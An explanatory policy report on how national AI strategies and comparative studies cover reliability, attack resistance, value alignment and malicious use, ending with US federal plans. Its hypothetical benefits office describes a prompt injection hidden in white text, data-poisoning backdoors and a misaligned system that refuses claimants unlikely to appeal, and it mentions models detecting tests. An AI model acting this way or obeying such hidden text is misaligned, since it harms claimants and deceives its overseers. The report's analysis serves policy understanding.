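# Which AI safety topics national AI strategies cover and which they leave out

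## What a national AI strategy is, and four safety topics it may cover

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what it wants its country to gain from artificial intelligence and how it plans to achieve this. Most include plans for research, for training workers and for using AI in public offices, along with some account of the risks. They are not always called strategies. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) also included "action plans", "strategic programs" and "policy frameworks". They required every document to be strictly about AI and to cover the whole country. This report uses the same two conditions to define a strategy.

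A digital strategy with a chapter on AI fails the first condition. Canada's AI strategies for its federal public service and for its defence department and armed forces fail the second. Excluding such documents can understate a government's safety policy, because the government may discuss attacks on AI systems in a defence or cybersecurity paper instead of its national strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suspect something similar explains why national security appeared as a goal less often than they expected.

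### Strategies, laws and principles

Unlike a law, a national AI strategy is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, which is a law, bans certain uses of AI. Since August 2025 it has also required companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to assess risks and disclose information, among other duties. Some countries have both a strategy and a law. Italy published a strategy in 2024 and in September 2025 became the first EU member state to pass its own AI law. Many strategies promise legislation, but these promises have no legal force until a parliament acts on them.

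A strategy is harder to distinguish from a set of ethical principles. Faveri and Bhasin divide the contents of a policy into goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it will pursue them) and principles (the values it will respect). A strategy normally has all three, while a set of ethical principles contains only values and gives ministries nothing to do. Some strategies come close to this. Faveri and Bhasin judge the joint strategy of the Nordic and Baltic countries to be more a declaration of shared values than a plan anyone could carry out.

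Canada usually gets the credit for the first national AI strategy, in 2017, though it was closer to a research grant than to a plan for the whole economy. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the budget of the first phase at $125 million, for research chairs, training and three AI institutes. In July 2017, China's State Council released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United Arab Emirates launched a strategy that October, and the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* dates Finland's to the same month. *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, set a more modest target than China's, to make Finland a leading country in applying AI.

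The number of countries with a strategy then rose quickly, to 49 by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 by the end of 2025, with about 30 more in preparation. Emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

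The early strategies dealt mainly with research money, talent and broad ethical commitments. Faveri and Bhasin observe that the second generation gives more weight to safety frameworks, along with computing power and control over data. Governments wrote the first strategies mostly to gain researchers and growth and gave safety more weight only later, so its patchy coverage is unsurprising.

### Four ways for a benefits office to go wrong

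"Safety" is too broad a word to look for in a strategy, so it helps to split it into four topics. Their differences are easier to see in a single example, a hypothetical ministry that uses an AI system to screen disability benefit claims. The system reads each application and the medical letters sent with it, then recommends payment, refusal or a closer look by a caseworker.

Reliability means that a system does what its makers built it to do, including in conditions it did not meet in training. Suppose the ministry's system learned from ten years of past claims, very few of them from people with rare illnesses. When someone with such an illness applies, the system has nothing similar to go on and recommends refusal, without flagging the case as unusual. Specialists call this an out-of-distribution failure, and it can happen even when nobody has tampered with the system and its goal is the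 right one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, defines reliability more narrowly, as consistent performance under the conditions a system was designed for. The wider sense suits public services better, since a benefits office cannot choose who applies.

Resistance to attack means that a system keeps working correctly when someone tries to deceive, corrupt or steal it. For example, a claimant might upload a medical letter containing an instruction to approve the claim, written in white text on the white page so that a caseworker won't see it. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read is called prompt injection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than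 100 contributors, lists defences against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

An attacker can also tamper with the training data before the model is built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever the model's size. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Theft is a risk too, because a fraudster with a stolen copy of the screening system could test claims on it privately until one passed.

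Value alignment means that the goals a system pursues match what its developers, users and society want. Newcomers find it the hardest topic to tell apart from reliability. Suppose the contractor trained the screening system to keep spending per claim low because it thought the old office had been wasteful. The system then learns that refusing valid claims from people who seldom appeal lowers spending the most. It performs very well on the measure it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the objective developers wrote down only roughly matches the one they had in mind. A more capable system would make the problem worse because it would be better at finding people who do not appeal.

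Casper and Mindermann borrow two questions from systems engineering. Verification means asking "did I build the system right?" and validation means asking "did I build the right system?" The system that makes mistakes on rare illnesses fails verification because it does not meet its specification. The cost-cutting system may pass verification, and only validation would show that its specification was wrong. The two questions do not match the two topics exactly, because a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification if that goal happens to fit all the training examples, and this is also a failure of alignment.

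Alignment also depends on whose wishes count. Bengio and colleagues allow that misalignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the minister is privately pleased with the refusals, the system is aligned with its owner but badly misaligned with the claimants. A strategy that promises AI in line with "our values" leaves open whose values those are.

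Researchers most fear that misaligned systems will lead to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The benefits system is far from this point, since the ministry can switch it off. The worry concerns far more capable systems, but some early signs already cause practical problems. Casper and Mindermann report that models that can tell when they are being tested have become a major problem for safety testing. Bengio and colleagues also describe a slower version, passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI. A ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers and forgotten how to judge claims by hand may not dare to switch the system off, even though it still can.

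Malicious use is when a person uses a working AI system to do harm. The system need not belong to the ministry. A fraud ring could use an ordinary chatbot to write several hundred plausible claims, each with its own life story and forged doctor's letter, and the ministry would still receive them even if its own screening software were perfect. Bengio and colleagues find that scams and fraud with AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. Malicious use also includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, where the stakes are much higher.

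### Where the topics run together

Real cases often fall under two topics. If the fraud ring hides instructions in its forged letters, it is misusing one AI system to attack another. If the chatbot refuses to forge a doctor's letter and the ring finds a wording that gets around the refusal (a "jailbreak"), the ring has attacked the chatbot to misuse it. A strategy that commits money to protecting models against jailbreaks therefore helps with both topics.

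Unreliable and misaligned systems can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the claimant receives the same letter of refusal either way. The pattern of mistakes gives some evidence of which kind of system is at fault. Errors from inexperience should fall on unusual cases and go in both directions, with some people wrongly paid, while errors from a bad goal should lean towards whatever the goal rewards. The remedies differ more sharply. More examples of rare illnesses would help the unreliable system, but a cost-cutting system given more data and the same objective will refuse valid claims more skilfully.

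The terms are also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues use "robustness" to mean safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks, so a government that promises robust AI may mean reliability, resistance to attack or both. In Chinese, a single word covers both safety and security. The term alone seldom shows which meaning a government intends, so readers have to look at what the government proposes to do about the problem.

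"Ethical AI" is the most misleading label, because almost every government uses it. Faveri and Bhasin identified ten components of the idea in strategies, including privacy, transparency, human dignity, diversity and explainability. Only two of the ten, reliability and "safe and responsible AI", relate to the topics above. A benefits system could guard every claimant's data, publish its rules, give reasons for each refusal and treat all ethnic groups alike, yet still follow an instruction hidden in white text. These aims are serious, and a claimant may well care more about privacy than about prompt injection, but a government can pursue them all without covering any of the four safety topics.

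The meaning of "trustworthy" is even less predictable. Casper and Mindermann use the word for a programme of technical safety research that spans all four topics, but in a national strategy it may mean little more than that the public should feel comfortable. Even the word "safety" can mislead. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, has a results table with a column headed "safety" that records the combined prominence of ethics, governance and risk management.

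### Named, assigned, funded

A strategy can mention a topic without committing the government to do anything about it, so this report distinguishes three degrees of coverage. A topic is named if the strategy mentions it, assigned if the strategy gives some body a task on it, and funded if the strategy commits money to it. These categories were made for this report and are not an established scale.

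In the benefits office example, the sentence "AI in public services must be reliable" names reliability as a topic. "The national audit office will test every benefit-screening system before use and publish the results" assigns it to an agency. If the strategy also sets out a sum and a period of years for the testing, the topic is funded. Canada's second phase has an example of this strongest form, on a subject close to safety. It allocated $8.6 million over five years, from 2021, for the Standards Council of Canada to advance AI standards, so anyone can later ask the Council how it used the money.

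A strategy can mention a safety topic in one sentence without offending another ministry or making any official answerable for it. An early study by the Washington think tank Brookings, *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, covered 34 national plans and more than 1,700 pages. It found that most plans lacked enough detail on who would be responsible and by when, or any measure of success. The plans also tended to ignore funding, and the study called them "far more aspirational than practical". That sample is old and the field has grown since, but similar criticism continues. In June 2026, *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) described the latest Canadian document as "light on timelines and details". Stanford HAI similarly warns that its own map of strategies records policy intent, not progress.

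Faveri and Bhasin worry about a worse case, ethics washing, in which governments adopt the language of ethics without matching commitments and lose public trust as a result. The same could happen with safety. A mention of a safety topic still has some value because it shows that somebody in government knew of the problem, and a later budget or law may build on it, but it is weak evidence that anyone is working on the problem now.

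The degrees can overstate or understate a government's work on a topic. A later government may cut the funding promised in a strategy. General research funding can also pay for safety work that the strategy never names. A Canadian research chair might spend a whole career on alignment, for example, and the 2017 programme would still not count as covering the topic. Some of the most relevant work also happens outside the strategy. The Government of Canada lists its AI Safety Institute, one of several state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, among its "other" AI initiatives, separate from the Pan-Canadian strategy. A topic missing from a strategy may therefore still be covered elsewhere in the government's policy.

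## How comparative studies sort and count safety topics

Researchers usually compare dozens of national AI strategies by coding them, which means reading each document against a list of topics (a codebook) and recording which topics appear. This produces counts, for example that 68 of 74 strategies endorse the ethical use of AI. The counts depend on which documents the researchers choose to read, which topics they list, and how much a government has to write about a topic for it to be recorded. These choices matter a lot for safety because a long strategy may cover value alignment or resistance to attack in a single sentence, without using either term.

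### Counting words, then themes

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), an early comparison, relied mostly on a computer to analyze 27 sets of AI principles, only four of them from governments. It gave each of ten topics a list of keywords. "Safety" had keywords such as "validation", "test" and "human control", while "security" had "cyberattack" and "hacks". A separate topic covered artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses them).

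To catch synonyms, Zeng and colleagues used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used, in this case in a large body of news text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so a computer can rank words by their closeness to a keyword. The researchers went down each ranking until they met a word that plainly meant something else, then discarded it and everything below it. They added the remaining words to the topic's keywords and counted a document as covering the topic if it contained any of them even once.

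This method is quick, but it ignores context. The researchers give the example of "race", which refers to an arms race between developers in one document and to discrimination in another. Counting topics also favored breadth over depth. One set of principles covered eight of the ten topics in little detail and tied for seventh by topics, but came only 16th by keywords. The software company SAP wrote at length about safety, privacy, fairness and collaboration, and came tenth by keywords but only joint 14th by topics. Most of the 27 documents had nothing on general AI or superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues urged future drafters to plan for both.

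Fatima, Desouza and Dawson (2020) analysed the content of 34 national plans in *National strategic artificial intelligence plans*. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, dates these plans to between October 2016 and January 2020 and explains that the team judged a theme's prominence by how many plans covered it. The most prominent themes were the public services and industries that governments wanted AI to improve. Data came next, along with concerns about exchanging it, regulating it and keeping it private and secure. Data security overlaps with resistance to attack, but a ministry can keep its records secure and still use a model that a carefully worded letter can fool.

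The Brookings article about the same 34 plans ranked them by how comprehensive they were. Italy came first, followed by France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States. The article warned that the ranking measured only breadth of coverage, not sophistication. A plan with one line on each of twenty subjects would outrank one that dealt thoroughly with ten. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), two of them from the same team, later used a finer scale in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*. They rated strategies high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development.

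### What 74 strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin worked on a larger scale, searching for a strategy from each of 205 states. They found 95 and excluded those they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 74 national documents, plus three regional strategies from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries. They counted documents rather than countries, so a government that has updated its strategy can appear more than once.

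The language rule may have excluded more strategies than the 11 the study reports, since its appendix lists 20 countries with strategies in other languages, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. The documents are also old for a 2026 study. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, including 18 from 2019, more than from any other year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so a total for all 74 mostly reflects what governments wrote before chatbots were widely used.

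Faveri and Bhasin call their coding "latent-inductive". "Latent" means that they looked for the idea behind a passage, whatever its wording, and "inductive" means that they took the codes from the strategies themselves rather than from an existing list. They read every strategy once to find recurring ideas and build the codebook, then again to apply it. Whenever a code fitted, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet. For example, they recorded Spain's promise of training grants for AI as evidence for a code about increasing the number of highly skilled workers and graduate students. Saving the passages is a strength because someone else could use them to check the coding decisions. Faveri and Bhasin do not report how often two people coding the same strategy would have agreed.

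In the last step they turned each code into a 1 if it was present in a strategy and a 0 if it was absent, and added up the results. These are some of the totals that Faveri and Bhasin report:

| Code | Type | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
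| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

The type column affects how to read the lower figures. The human rights row counts only strategies that mention rights among their goals, and the codebook places this code under the goal of becoming an AI leader. A separate code covers human rights as a principle, so the other 51 strategies may still list rights among their principles.

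Four codes in the codebook relate to safety. "Ensure Safety and Security" is an approach under human-centred AI. "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Mentions Reliability of AI" fall under the principle of ethical use, and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" falls under the principle of having a regulatory framework. The codebook's broad goals are leadership, capacity, benefits to society, competitiveness, attracting businesses, and national security with law and order. None of them concerns safe AI systems. Since the codes came from the strategies, this is consistent with governments having treated safety as a condition on their plans and rarely as a goal.

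The text of the study gives no totals for the four safety codes. It reports only that mentions of reliability rose notably after 2020, which Faveri and Bhasin take as a sign that governments were moving beyond broad ethics towards more technical principles. For all their trends over time, they caution that raw totals make 2019 look more important than it was because so many strategies came out that year, while percentages would swing wildly in a year like 2017, when there were only three.

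Even exact totals would be hard to use for the four safety topics, because only the reliability code matches one of them. The codebook has no code for value alignment, resistance to attack or malicious use. The other safety codes each combine safety with something else (security, responsibility or ethical risks), so a high total could come almost entirely from passages about the other subject. A passage about hackers tricking an AI system may well be coded under "Ensure Safety and Security", and one about AI-assisted fraud under law and order, but the totals don't count such passages separately.

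### One sentence and a funded programme

Suppose three imaginary governments publish strategies. Strategy A contains the sentence "AI in our country will be safe and secure" and nothing more on the subject. Strategy B gives the national standards agency $40 million over five years to attack every AI system that public offices want to buy, and to publish the results. Strategy C pays for a university group to study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It describes this as basic research and never uses the words "safe" or "ethical". A coder using two of Faveri and Bhasin's codes would probably score them like this:

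| Imaginary strategy | "Ensure Safety and Security" | "Support National AI Research" | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence | 1 | 0 | Named safety |
| B: testing programme | 1 | 0 | Funded work on resistance to attack |
| C: alignment research | 0 | 1 | Funded work on value alignment |

Strategies A and B get the same score, although one commits the government to nothing and the other to $40 million of work. Strategy C scores lower on safety than A does for a single sentence, and C's alignment research is counted only under a code that 71 of the 74 real strategies also have.

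The scores would also hide change. Country B would still score 1 if a new government cancelled the testing programme but kept a sentence about secure AI in its updated strategy. Country A would still score 1 if it turned its sentence into a programme. A study of convergence that uses such scores can therefore measure whether governments are coming to mention the same things, but not whether they are coming to do them. Faveri and Bhasin know this problem well, and their worry about ethics washing is about strategies that get a 1 too easily.

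Coding topics as present or absent still has advantages. Two readers usually agree more easily on whether a document mentions a topic than on how seriously the government takes it. The method also works on strategies of very different lengths. A 0 (absent) is better evidence than a 1 (present), because if a careful coder finds no mention of national security as a goal, the strategy almost certainly has no funded programme for it, whereas a 1 could mean anything from a passing phrase to a large budget.

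This advantage disappears when the codebook lacks the topic. The 0s that 59 strategies have for national security are a finding about those strategies, but value alignment has no column, so no strategy could get a 0 for it. The codebook would look the same whether no strategy discussed alignment, leaving the authors no passages from which to make a code, or, say, twenty strategies gave it a sentence each and the authors filed those sentences under ethics.

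Inductive coding makes this worse for the topics that governments neglect most, because the less the strategies mention a topic, the less likely it is to get a code. A topic that every government left out would not appear in the results at all. The study therefore doesn't show that none of the 74 strategies mentions alignment. At least one British strategy mentions misaligned AI, and the United Kingdom is on Faveri and Bhasin's list of countries with a strategy available in English. They suggest adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook in future, which would help, but a single code would still combine the four topics.

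### Starting from a list of risks

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) checked government documents against an existing list of AI risks. The study was a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Their list comes from *The AI Risk Repository*, in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The list includes all four safety topics. Reliability corresponds to "Lack of capability or robustness", and resistance to attack corresponds to "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". Alignment appears as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", a category that includes reward hacking,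 where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Malicious use has three categories, one for disinformation and surveillance, one for cyberattacks and weapons, and one for fraud and targeted manipulation.

The match is not exact, because the reliability category also includes systems that are not good enough for the job, and the attack category includes weaknesses in hardware and programming tools. But the categories separate things that Faveri and Bhasin's codes combine. They also don't depend on what governments have written, so a researcher can find that a category is almost empty. For example, one of the 24 categories is the welfare and rights of AI systems. Few people would have expected to find this topic in legislation, and the project could report that it hardly appears there.

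The project took its documents from AGORA, an archive described in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). AGORA collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. Screeners leave out documents that mention AI only in passing or in background sections, such as the "findings of Congress" that open many American bills. They also leave out older general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though they would include a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI.

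AGORA has its own 77 codes, which human annotators apply more strictly than a keyword search would. They read the whole document but count only its operative text, meaning the parts that require, fund or set up something. A second annotator checks the work. To test the method, two separate pairs of people coded the same 21 documents. Their overall agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. Trained people therefore disagree quite often about some topics, even with written definitions and a yes-or-no question.

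The archive splits large laws with scattered AI provisions, such as the yearly American defence act, into a separate entry for each relevant part. One defence act can therefore count several times, while a long law devoted entirely to AI may count once. This may raise the totals for subjects that defence committees care about, including the security of AI systems, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

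### A language model as the reader

Checking about 1,000 documents for 24 risks takes about 24,000 judgments, too many for a small team to make by hand, so the project used a large language model. According to CSET, the team had five models and six human reviewers assess the same six documents, compared the results and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then classified more than 950 documents from AGORA.

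Testing a model on six documents can rule out a bad one, but it is weak evidence that a model that passes is reliable. The six documents make up less than one per cent of the archive, and a rare risk might not come up in any of them. A model could agree with the reviewers about privacy, which comes up very often, and still be poor at recognising a passage about misaligned goals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, its researchers check individual results and adjust the tool when they find mistakes.

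The team's April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 documents and adds information on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a law is in force, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A summary with the same title in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the researchers also replaced the pilot's five-point scale with three grades (no, minimal and good coverage) because these proved more reliable. They also rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

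The three grades improve on scoring topics 1 or 0. Strategy A's single sentence would presumably count as minimal coverage and strategy B's testing programme as good coverage. But the grades don't measure funding, so a bill that sets careful rules for testing AI systems and provides no budget could earn the top grade.

### Where the four topics rank

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the updated results, the five risks that the most documents cover are attacks on AI systems, lack of robustness, privacy, lack of transparency and "governance failure". The five that the fewest cover are AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. AI pursuing its own goals and the three categories of malicious use are in neither group, so each ranks between sixth and nineteenth out of 24.

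These positions are more informative beside the earlier survey of risk classifications by Slattery and colleagues, most of which did not come from legislators:

| Safety topic | Category in the risk list | Share of risk classifications that include it | Place among 24 risks in government documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Top five |
| Resistance to attack | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | Top five |
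| Value alignment | AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 6th to 19th |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 6th to 19th |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 6th to 19th |
| Malicious use | Fraud and manipulation | 40% | 6th to 19th |

Attacks on AI systems are the least common of the six topics in the risk classifications but among the most common in the government documents. They also ranked near the top in the 2025 pilot, so the result does not depend on the new scoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may reflect how mature a subject is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks for it already exist, and how easily a risk fits established regulatory concepts. That seems plausible here, because governments have had cybersecurity agencies and procurement rules for decades and can extend these to AI by adding a clause or two.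 By contrast, before governments founded AI safety institutes, few had an office that could have examined whether a model had learned the wrong goal.

The ratings in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* record what a document discusses. They do not support the claim about resources in an earlier text on the map, which drew the stronger conclusion that legislators were willing to dedicate attention and resources to model safety. Many of the rated documents have no force, and a defunct bill with a good section on cyberattacks counts as much as a statute. Of the documents with the form of binding law, learnbydoingwithsteven gives 44 per cent as in force, 43 per cent as defunct and 12 per cent as proposals.

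### How the model misread "governance failure"

"Governance failure" should not be among the five most covered risks. Slattery and colleagues define it as inadequate rules and oversight that cannot keep up with AI. It ranked among the most covered risks in the pilot, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative later added a note that the model's classifications for this category were too unreliable to use. The probable cause is that almost every AI law mentions oversight or risk management, and the model tended to classify such language as discussion of governance failing. The updated summary still lists the category in the top five, with a general warning that the model overestimates coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance.

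Without that category, one of the fourteen risks in the middle moves into the top five, possibly one of the malicious use categories or AI pursuing its own goals. The same kind of error may affect other categories. "Secure" and "reliable" are stock words in American documents about AI, and a model that classifies "oversight" as a discussion of governance failure could also classify "secure and reliable AI" as coverage of attacks and robustness. Value alignment has no such stock phrase, so part of the gap between it and the two leading safety topics could come from how the model classifies text. This is a guess that the validation study might settle.

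A larger limit is that most of the documents are American. When AGORA opened in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents were American federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The archive has grown several times over since then, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative still describes it as mostly English-language documents from the American government, many of them federal proposals, and warns against taking the results as a picture of AI governance worldwide. The archive also isn't a collection of national strategies, so readers can learn a good deal from its rankings about what members of Congress put into AI bills, but very little about what Kenya or China put into a national plan.

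### Grading what a document does

Some researchers score documents by how much they require. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026) rates prominent AI policies on each risk, and gives the top score of 3 only if the policy has provisions and a means of enforcing them. Only 2 per cent of the scores are 3s, almost all of them for the EU's AI Act and its law on digital services. A study that recorded only whether each policy covers a risk would have found far more coverage, but could not have shown how little of it is enforceable.

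*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives "alignment and control" the highest average rating of its eight groups of risks, at 1.04, compared with 0.73 for security and conflict and 0.30 for economic risks. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's results, AI pursuing its own goals ranks somewhere in the middle. The two studies group risks differently and cover different documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* includes commitments by AI companies, which write about controlling their own models more readily than legislators do. Readers therefore can't learn much from a claim that governance "covers" or "neglects" alignment unless they know which documents it is based on.

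An average of 1.04 is also modest on a scale that goes up to 3. So few scores reach 3 that most of the average must come from mentions and from provisions that nobody has the power to enforce.

Finer scales are harder to apply consistently, because each extra grade gives readers another thing to disagree about. The MIT project cut its scale from five points to three to improve reliability, and AGORA's annotators could not always agree even on a yes or no. Sorting topics into named, assigned and funded avoids some of this difficulty, because each degree depends on a plain question about the text. Two coders could disagree about whether strategy B's testing programme deserves a "high" or a "medium", but they would be unlikely to disagree about whether it has $40 million in funding.

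## The United States: research plans from 2016 to 2023 and the 2025 Action Plan

The American federal government published three research plans, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, that set priorities for the research federal agencies fund. Its Action Plan of July 2025 also covers industry, the armed forces and foreign policy. All four documents count as strategies here because they are wholly about AI and apply to the whole country. The research plans are narrower than most strategies, so their drafters could cover technical problems that a plan about jobs and data centres would normally skip.

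### Value alignment in a government plan, 2016

The first plan came out in October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) has seven strategies, and the fourth is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, gave four reasons why this is difficult. Nobody can test a system in every situation where it will be used. A system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways its makers did not foresee. People react to the same system differently, which affects how safely it works. The goals that programmers write down may differ from the ones they had in mind. The cost-cutting benefits system is an example of this last problem, which the Council already called goal misspecification.

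The Council wanted better methods of verification and validation to make AI systems more reliable. It expected that systems running unattended for long periods might have to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. Its example was NASA software that monitors machinery for signs of trouble. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software in a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The test showed that AI can help find faults in aircraft, which is a different problem from finding faults in AI.

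The passage on attacks is less dated, since it covers most of what people now mean by resistance to attack, apart from prompt injection and model theft. The Council warned that an attacker can contaminate the training data, modify the algorithm, or make a small change to an object so that a system no longer identifies it correctly. Its example was a prosthetic that fools a face recognition system.

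One more paragraph, headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", deals with systems that may one day rewrite much of their own software. The Council called for research on four things:

- self-monitoring, in which part of a system checks that its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- confinement, which stops a system from getting out while people are evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want instead of relying on a written objective
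- sets of values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself

This was early for a government. The Council's citations on safety included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper then four months old. Value learning also directly addresses the benefits office's problem, which was caused by the contractor's written objective.

Neither the safety strategy nor the plan's closing recommendations set a budget or name a lead agency for any of this. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the Council did not propose a share for safety. It recommended that agencies draw up a framework for carrying out the plan, said that new funding programmes "may need to be established", and suggested that officials consider forming a working group. In 2016, the United States had therefore named three of the four topics, including the one that governments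 most often leave out, but had not assigned any of them to an agency. Malicious use received much less attention, and the Council's remarks on misuse mostly concern careless or unfair use of data.

### Two updates and two executive orders

The White House's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government, universities, companies and allies. Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to Donald Trump, wrote in his covering letter that the plan did not define specific research agendas for agencies. It only described what federal research should look like overall. An agency could therefore ignore safety without departing from the plan.

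Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI four months earlier, in February 2019. Unlike a research plan, an executive order binds federal agencies. This one gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 180 days to plan the government's part in developing standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI. It also asked for standards that would make AI systems less vulnerable to malicious attack. The order had much less technical content than the 2016 plan and did not cover value alignment.

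The Biden administration published the third research plan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to AGORA's copy, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed the eight existing strategies, which include safety and security, and added a ninth on international cooperation. Reaffirming the eight strategies kept their topics in the plan but gave nobody new work to do. The plan also put more emphasis on people's rights and on new ways to reduce the risks of AI.

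In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. NIST had to write guidelines for testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to set up screening for purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. The executive order was less strict than its reputation suggests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation in it, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies.

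Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he called for a new plan.

### Safety research for high-stakes use

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) makes recommendations to federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first pillar opens with the removal of "red tape", and the drafters justify repealing Biden's order by saying that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This opening gives little sign of the plan's safety content.

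A later provision in the same pillar covers "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model and why it gives the answers it does. Control means keeping a system within set limits even if it doesn't behave as its developers hoped, and adversarial robustness means resistance to attack. The Action Plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes its behaviour hard to predict.

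The 2025 Action Plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, lead a programme on all three subjects with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The plan also recommends that the three subjects be priorities in a new national research plan, and that several agencies organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security weaknesses, among other things.

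The Action Plan justifies this research mainly on military grounds. Unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake", so better understanding would let the government use AI more fully in national security. In 2016 the Council was concerned instead that a system might drift away from its designers' goals. Both concerns call for much of the same research, since a tool that revealed a model's goals would help with either. But the justification is likely to affect which problems researchers take up first. A national security programme would clearly cover a drone that misidentifies a target in bad weather, but not a benefits system that has learned to refuse people who seldom appeal.

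### Tests, attacks and pathogens

The Action Plan addresses reliability mainly through its evaluation programme. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines so that federal agencies can test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and NSF are to invest in testbeds, where developers can try out systems in realistic settings such as farming, transport and health care. The Action Plan suggests that regulators explore the use of evaluations "over time", but it does not recommend requiring any system to pass one before it is used.

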